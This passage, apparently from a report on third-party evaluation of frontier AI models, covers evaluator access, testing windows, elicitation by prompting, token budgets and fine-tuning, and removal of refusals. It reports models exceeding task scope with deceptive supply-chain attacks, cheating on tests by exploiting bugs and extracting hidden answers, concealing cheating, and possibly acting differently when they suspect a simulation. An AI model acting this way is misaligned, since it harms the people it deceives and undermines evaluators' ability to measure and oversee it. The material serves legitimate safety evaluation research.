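The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, ties access to what is being evaluated instead of defining levels. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It recommends that developers share system prompts, internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and allow fine-tuning where the model's users can fine-tune. Tying access to the question makes sense, because a test of whether a filter blocks bomb-making questions does not need gradients. But AEF-1 cannot make a developer and an evaluator agree on what access is sufficient.

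SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, applies it by testing snapshots as close as possible to the version the public will get. It also requests snapshots without filters or safety fine-tuning. It discloses which configurations it had, and if it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. A developer can still refuse the request, but readers will know from the disclosure. Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose similar disclosure for all evaluators in *Audit Cards* (2025), a reporting template with entries for the level of access and for the computing power, time and money available.

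Developers have been less willing to commit to a fixed minimum. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes outside assessments that are "fit-for-purpose" and take place "where appropriate". RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which followed a meeting of around 40 experts from laboratories, evaluators and policy institutes, reported that access still had no shared operational definition.

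### How long evaluators get

The Code treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. They found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run public benchmarks, try basic prompts and find obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. A team with only a few days might not have fixed the tool problems that initially limited o1's performance in the government tests.

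A model may still change during a long evaluation window, but AL1's access to checkpoints partly makes up for this. Evaluators could build and debug their tests on an early checkpoint, then spend a few days repeating the most important ones on the final version.

For models released in 2026, evaluators' own reports are the natural place to look for the length of the testing window. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, and its policy is to disclose how long it had and whether a short window affected its judgement. The number of days does not fully show how much work evaluators could do, because staffing also matters. Charnock and colleagues assume the same staffing when they compare windows, but two evaluators with four weeks have fewer working hours than ten evaluators with one week.

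### What can make up for what

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company unable to support a long evaluation can partly compensate by giving evaluators richer information or deeper access to the model. A company that wants to keep its training methods secret can offer deeper model access instead of information.

Log-probabilities are their main example of access that saves time. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. Each sample is either right or wrong, so an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. An evaluator who can read the probability of the correct option gets the 30% directly. This works well for short answers. It works much less well for the tests that take the longest, in which the model reasons at length before answering or an agent issues hundreds of commands, because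 success then depends on an enormous number of possible paths and the evaluator still has to sample them.

Charnock and colleagues say that richer information can offset a short window, but also that a short window makes extra information less valuable because evaluators don't have time to use it. These claims are compatible if they concern different kinds of information. Working fine-tuning code saves labour from the first day, but a large archive of red-teaming transcripts takes days to read.

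One kind of access cannot always make up for the lack of another. A backdoor may be very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has the full training data and the model's specification. Deep access generally doesn't make up for a lack of time either, because evaluators typically need longer to use it. An evaluator who receives fine-tuning rights for one week, without the developer's settings, would nominally have much of AL2's model access but might spend the whole week getting the training to run properly.

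### One question at each level

Suppose an evaluator has 40 simulated networks for testing whether a model can break into company networks without human help, and the developer has said it will add protections if the model can get into half of them.

Without access before release, she can test only the public product, once it is already on sale. It refuses on 30 networks, fails on 8 and gets into 2. She can conclude that the product, with its current safeguards, gave her team very little help, but she doesn't know what the model would have done on the 30 networks where it refused.

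At AL1 she switches off the filters and uses the helpful-only version, which breaks into 10 networks. Its chain of thought shows that it misread a tool's output on several others. After she fixes the scaffold, it breaks into 14. The model can therefore break into at least 14 of the networks, and a competent team with good tools and four weeks could not get it into the other 26 without changing its weights. This is useful evidence of what customers who get past the safeguards could do, if they are no better at elicitation than she is. It is much weaker evidence of what someone who can train the model further could do.

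At AL2 she fine-tunes the model on worked solutions to other networks, and it now gets into 17. She can also see from the log-probabilities that in one failure the model had a 5% chance of choosing the right command at the decisive step. An attacker who could retry that step 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting past it. Her conclusion can now cover an attacker who fine-tunes, but only with similar data and a similar budget. She should also report that the score would probably be higher for an attacker who can retry.

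At AL3 she trains the model with her own loss function and alters its activations directly. She also looks for signs that it recognises flaws it doesn't exploit. The score reaches 18, and the developer's full internal reports contain no higher score. She can conclude at most that her team brought the model just short of the threshold of 20, using methods like those available to someone who stole the weights and checking the results against the developer's. This doesn't prove that a thief would also fall short, because a thief may have more time or a better idea, and 18 is very close to 20.

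If the helpful-only version had gotten into 30 networks at AL1, she could have stopped there. Deeper access is most useful when the score is low and someone wants to rely on it being low.

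## Drawing out capability without changing the model

An evaluator can raise a model's score considerably without changing its weights by wording the task better, giving the model tools, and letting it try more often or for longer. These methods need query access, sometimes a great deal of it, but no special version of the model. The evaluator can also raise the score by asking for a version that doesn't refuse.

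### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The simplest step is to improve the prompt. The evaluator states the goal, the rules and the form the answer should take, and can add a few worked examples. One extra line of text fixes some failures. METR's guidelines on elicitation (2024) list facts that an evaluator can put in every prompt because models may lack them, such as the current date and how the tools work. All this requires only the access an ordinary customer has. An evaluator who tests the finished product should also ask to see the developer's standing instructions to the model, because they may conflict with her own.

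The evaluator can then let the model act. METR's minimum is a scaffold that lets the model reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and keep working on tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise its earlier work once the text passed 130,000 tokens and continue from the summary. Without something like this, an attempt ends when the window is full, even if the evaluator would have paid for it to continue.

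An evaluator can build a scaffold and connect it to the model through the developer's interface. But the model may do worse in that scaffold if the developer trained it to work in a different one. Advice from the developer helps. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold.

### Repeated attempts

Researchers usually report the effect of repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. To estimate it, the evaluator runs the same task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Then

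pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 100 runs. Its success rate is 2% per attempt, but for ten attempts the estimate is

1 − C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) = 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.19

or about 19%. The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.98¹⁰, gives 18%. It comes out too low on average, because underestimating the success rate lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

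The 19% is a rough figure. Two successes in 100 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. An evaluator who wants to know what a persistent attacker could do needs many more runs than one who only wants an average score.

Extra attempts are most useful to someone who can recognise a success. McFadyen and colleagues let six models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3 is an overestimate, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model knew which one. If an attacker cannot check the results, pass@k overstates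 how much the model helps.

### Larger token budgets

The evaluator can allow one long attempt instead of many short ones, so that the model can test an idea, find its mistake and try something else. The limit is usually a token budget, which covers everything the model reads and writes during the attempt.

In March 2026, the UK institute (AISI) and Irregular, which runs its own private hacking evaluations, reported the effects of raising their token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI said a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which is a little over 5 points per doubling.

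Single runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, even a 2% success rate means spending about $500 per success, which many attackers could afford. Evaluators spend far more because they have to repeat many tasks many times.

The benefit varies by subject. McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, compared the usual budgets on five benchmarks with larger ones and averaged the gains over six models:

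| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
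| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. The HealthBench result is more surprising, since a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and the models differed widely.

Models perform much better on hacking tasks when given larger token budgets. On AISI's 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, defined here as the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models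 also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for its successor.

### Switching off filters and removing refusals

An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test a helpful-only version or to switch the filters off. AISI switches the filters off in its hacking tests, and OpenAI has confirmed that AISI disabled the company's classifiers to measure underlying capability. For the same reason, AISI has given agents access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have. In one exercise, however, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations.

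Even with the filters off, the ordinary model may refuse, and the evaluator may record its refusals as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a version it calls "railfree", and the raw chain of thought. An evaluator with two versions can test both on harmless tasks of similar difficulty to check that they are about equally capable, then use the unrestricted one for the dangerous tasks.

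AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off before the model's public release in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model carried a simulated supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. During the simulation, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

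These attacks were outside the scope of the task the model had been given, so the 29.2% reflects both its ability to carry them out and its tendency to try. The figure is a minimum for ability, because the model may have been capable of the attack in runs where it didn't try. The wording of the instructions also mattered, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI specified that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

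### How METR sorts failures

When an agent fails, the evaluator has to decide whether to blame the model or the setup. METR's guidelines have her begin with a set of development tasks. She reads the records of the failed runs, fixes the most important causes and tries again. Once she has dealt with the main causes, she runs the agent on a separate set of test tasks and sorts the remaining failures into three types:

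- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals, broken tools, crashes, and giving up with most of the budget left. The evaluator should correct these even on the test tasks, by rerunning the task, patching the fault and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or lose track of something it read earlier. The evaluator should try to reduce such failures on the development tasks, but leave them as failures on the test tasks.
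- Trade-offs have an easy fix for one task that could cause trouble on others. An agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes, for instance, but may run out of tokens. The evaluator can either correct trade-offs during the test or do her best on the development tasks and accept what remains.

Some of a model's bad habits look like inability. METR considers a habit spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a correctable habit, but if it sometimes overestimates too, it is probably bad at judging difficulty.

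How an evaluator corrects for spurious failures can change the score considerably. Suppose an agent completes 12 of 30 test tasks, refuses 5, fails 3 because of broken tools and fails 10 because of reasoning errors. Its raw score is 40%. If the evaluator counts the 8 refusals and tool failures as successes, the score is 67%. If she fixes the causes and reruns those tasks, and the agent completes 4 of them, it is 53%. Rerunning is better, but for the refusals it may require a helpful-only version of the model. Without one, she has to choose between a score that is probably too low and one that is probably too high.

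A failure labelled "real" doesn't prove that the model can't do the task. METR acknowledges that such failures may come from a scaffold that is not sophisticated enough, so the category contains failures that nobody has yet found a way to fix. METR had not carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines, and it described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It hoped that a small, experienced team could do this amount of elicitation within a month, which is about as long as the testing window in the European Code of Practice.

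### AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The pass@k estimator gives about a 71% chance of at least one complete takeover in three attempts.

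This result depended on the token budget. No model that AISI tested completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint had never completed it. Neither range had active defenders, so the results apply to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

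AISI's next range, "Zero Energy", was much harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, excluding a run cut short by an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

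Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At least half of its successful runs therefore used more than the 50 million tokens that AISI allows on its shorter challenges. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and thought a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

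The test also had a misconfigured router, which helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Errors in a test environment can therefore make a model look either more or less capable than it is, so an evaluator needs to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

### When the model cheats

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on what counts as a success. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.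 In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The highest may overstate the model's engineering ability, although breaking into a test is itself evidence of some hacking skill. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

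Clearer instructions might reduce cheating, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluator could reword the task and run it again, but she would have to catch the cheating first. The Decoder reports that all five models in AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI found that models did not reliably admit cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their chain of thought. Evaluators therefore have to check what the agent did, even when they have access to its reasoning text.

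### When to stop

Evaluators can reasonably stop when more effort no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues treated a score curve as nearly flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. AISI hopes to use a similar check to set minimum budgets for its tests. If the curve is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

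A flat curve gives better evidence, but only about the method that produced it. The worst case includes every procedure the actor could use, while the curve covers one scaffold and one way of spending tokens. On HealthBench, for example, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, but allowing repeated submissions raised the share of runs that reached a fixed passing score by 14.2 points. Most of the gain came within three submissions. McFadyen and colleagues infer that refining an answer can help even where longer runs do not. They also warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can produce a plateau.

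A plateau in one model's results may not carry over to the next model. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed AISI's results, because many models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Evaluators had good reason to use small budgets, but within a few months those budgets produced misleading results.

Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI suggests finding the budget at which this is lowest, since beyond it extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to spend an evaluator's money but a poor way to find the worst case, because an attacker who needs to break into one particular network may be willing to pay much more than the lowest cost per success.

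METR would have evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to beat their score. If that team succeeds with a different scaffold, the first team's method had limited its score. If it fails, there is more reason to think the model itself is the limit, provided the second team had equally good access and didn't just repeat the first team's approach.

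## Drawing out capability by fine-tuning

Unlike better prompts, better tools and larger budgets, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A short run can bring out an ability that the model refused to use or seemed not to have.

### Revealing an ability and teaching one

Post-training often changes what a model does without removing what it could do before. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. Further training can undo the wrapper with far less data than building the ability would take.

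Refusals are the best-known example. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments on removing them by fine-tuning. One team undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Another needed about a hundred examples, and a third removed the protections of a closed model through its fine-tuning interface. Even training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

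When fine-tuning raises a score on a dangerous task, it may have revealed an ability that was already in the weights or taught the model a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference matters for safety because bringing out a latent ability can take very little data and computing, so people with few resources may be able to do it. Teaching a new ability requires supplying the missing information, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with training.

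Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its training data. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss on that answer is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a coin-flip guess and 0 for certainty. The evaluator records the loss ℓᵢ on each of n training examples just before the model trains on it. She then subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the trained model, whose average loss on new examples is L:

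EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and after 100 training examples both average 0.1 bits on new questions. If the first model reaches that level after four examples, its EDL is 4 × (1 − 0.1), or 3.6 bits. If the second improves steadily over all 100, its EDL is about 45 bits. Both finish with the same loss, but the first probably had most of the ability before fine-tuning.

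Quick improvement during fine-tuning does not prove that a model already had the capability. Using theory and toy models, Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes resolve much of the uncertainty about the rule behind the data. They also find that a model's scores can jump early in fine-tuning because it has learned the format of the answers.

Factual knowledge can be checked more directly. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) studied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. They chose facts that the model knew and that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. The retraining could not have taught the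 model the test answers, so if it got them right, the information must still have been in the weights.

They reported the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pre-training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method that left the model's other abilities largely intact, so most of the information had remained in the model. This check is harder to apply to skills. Practice on one hacking challenge may teach a model something new that helps with the next, so an evaluator can't easily find two sets of challenges that are independent the way two dates are. Deeb and Roger had to filter an existing set of questions on hazardous knowledge because some tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions.

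### How much training it takes

Researchers seldom know which hidden abilities a real model has, so they can't easily tell whether a method has found them all. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding known abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good performance by fine-tuning without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

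On tasks with long written answers, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, and training could recover abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

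Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem than having too few. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the hidden level, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a real safety test. Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to measure its abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Claude 3 was more capable than its predecessor, that training might not have shown it.

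An evaluator without good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, provided she can recognise a correct answer. This often worked in the password experiments, but it did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward. This is a serious limitation for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write the demonstrations and a model that starts badly enough produces no correct answers to reinforce.

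Real hidden abilities may also be harder to recover than the ones in this study, because the researchers trained their models to do the task well before locking them. In a separate experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also didn't try to imitate a developer who deliberately makes a model resistant to fine-tuning.

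In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tested a stronger lock based on circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the hidden ability from both ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones, while steering (altering the model's activations as it runs) did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. They concluded that evaluators should fine-tune where they can.

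In all these experiments, the model already had the ability. O'Brien and colleagues studied what happens when a model never acquires it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% to 9% of all documents, and the models showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subject. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by post-training methods.

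O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 fine-tuning steps a lot in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 already has the computers, code and skill to run thousands more. They think good data may be the real obstacle, since the relatively harmless collection of documents and questions they drew on cost its makers over $200,000. An attacker would need more dangerous material, which could be harder to get.

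Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when given a passage containing the answer, and no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model but tests it without documents or a search tool can therefore miss an ability that the combination would produce. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a person could find the same passage with the same search tool, the model may offer little uplift.

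### What fine-tuning can show about future jailbreaks

Even if customers of a closed model can change only their prompts, fine-tuning could be a useful test of the model if it shows roughly how far a future jailbreak might get. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this to engineers designing a structure to bear several times the expected load.

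They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and obtained 65 versions with different degrees of suppression. They tested each version with five attacks that changed the prompt and six that changed the model, including several kinds of fine-tuning. The results below are accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Each method's results come from the version that best combined forgetting with general usefulness.

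| Version of the model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack that changed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who only prompted the rerouted model would have concluded that it had almost no knowledge of the subject. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. With six of the eight methods, even one step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The TAR model resisted best, but it had little practical use because it had trouble producing fluent text.

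The better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Che and colleagues then tried an attack that AISI had developed privately and most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. An evaluator who treated the fine-tuned score as a ceiling for prompt attacks would therefore have been wrong on one version with the original attacks and on five with AISI's.

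These counts are weaker evidence than 65 independent successes, because the versions all came from one base model and nearly all were snapshots from the same eight training runs. On the original model (top row of the table), which had no suppressed knowledge, a prompt attack did better than any attack that changed the model. Fine-tuning was a conservative test of suppressed knowledge, but it may not always outdo good prompting.

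The scores may also overstate how much knowledge the model recovered. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the same public set of questions. A rise from 26% to 57% could therefore come partly from learning to guess, although a rise to 71% is harder to explain that way.

Che and colleagues also asked whether changes to the model could predict the worst result a prompt attack would achieve. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose modestly, from 0.77 when they used only other prompt attacks to 0.83 when they included changes to the model. Some of the milder changes, such as fine-tuning on unrelated text, tracked the success of prompt attacks, while fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as a cautious estimate. An evaluator might use the first kind to compare models and the second to look for an upper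 limit.

### Testing a model before releasing its weights

For a model with public weights, fine-tuning directly tests something users can do. Developers have not always run this test. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include attacks that changed the model. Wallace and colleagues did include such attacks before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, basing them on the well-funded adversary they had defined.

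The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general capabilities. They then trained it further, in one case for biology with a web browser and in the other for hacking with a command-line terminal.

The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. On OpenAI's tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one benchmark and scored lower on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data to address that weakness. In four outside tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing.

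Training for hacking made little difference when Wallace and colleagues tried it with 264 practice challenges. The small gain on harder, professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools and gave up too early, problems that have little to do with security. It had already had extensive training in such general skills. Supervised training on successful solutions and choosing among several possible actions at each step added no more than four points.

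From the trend in their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but so many failures would probably expose an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

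Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. An adversary with the same budget but better data or tools might have drawn out more capability.

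OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, and the researchers looked for signs that this had weakened the model. They compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without that cut, and the two performed about equally well on biology once both had stopped refusing. This seems to conflict with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, but they tried to remove nearly every relevant document, whereas half of a large collection may still teach a model most of what the whole would. A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, unless the developer also reports how much it removed and how the model responded to fine-tuning.

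The hacking result is the most out of date. In 2026 AISI reported that closed models could take over simulated networks in 32-step attacks, and *TamperBench* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind closed ones. A newer open-weight model may have the general skills that gpt-oss lacked, so training it for hacking could add much more capability than it did for gpt-oss. The comparison with o3 is also less useful now, because a model can match the best competitor of 2025 and still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a high level of risk.

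*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for analysing the harm open-weight models could do after malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. *TamperBench* offers a common set of attacks and defences so that researchers can compare results. It measures both whether the altered model complies with harmful requests and whether it still performs well on general tasks, because an attack that removes refusals but ruins the model's answers isn't much use to an attacker.

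*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. It also proposes a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones when capability is measured as released. This allowance is sensible when the only available score comes from the released version. If the evaluator has already fine-tuned the model, the higher score includes part of the allowance, and lowering the threshold by the full amount would count that part twice. She would still want some margin for attackers who do better than she did.

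In 2026, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, and METR has tested a "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models are closed, and these tests don't show how much more capability someone with the weights could draw out by fine-tuning.

### Whether the score is an upper bound

A fine-tuned score is most defensible as an upper bound on what people can get from a model by prompting alone. Che and colleagues found that a few training steps usually recovered at least as much suppressed knowledge as their strongest prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a handful of good demonstrations could bring out most of a hidden skill. If an evaluator trains a model competently on good examples and its score hardly changes, a large hidden ability becomes less likely. Wallace and colleagues add that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice has, so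 their result may be a fair ceiling for novices.

But the argument doesn't extend to people who can train the model themselves. The evaluator's run is just one of many that an attacker could try, and O'Brien and colleagues say that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case. A run of 16 steps may be enough to undo unlearning but far too short to teach biology to a model whose training data was filtered to exclude it. Poor demonstrations can also keep the score low, however long the training lasts.

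Training that adds knowledge can raise the score above anything the original model could have produced. Whether that score is too high depends on who is using the model. A thief with the weights can teach the model new things, so the worst case for theft should include what the model learns. A customer who can only write prompts can't do this. A single fine-tuned score can therefore overstate the risk from customers like this and understate the risk from thieves.

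The evidence for the conservative estimate is also narrow. Che and colleagues worked with one small model and tested knowledge mainly through multiple-choice questions. Breaking into networks requires an agent to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes over many hours. Their results don't show that a few steps of fine-tuning would match the best prompts and scaffolds on such a task.

Several controls can show which of these problems affects a particular score.

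| Possible problem | Effect on the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Too low | Plot the score against the amount of training and continue until it levels off |
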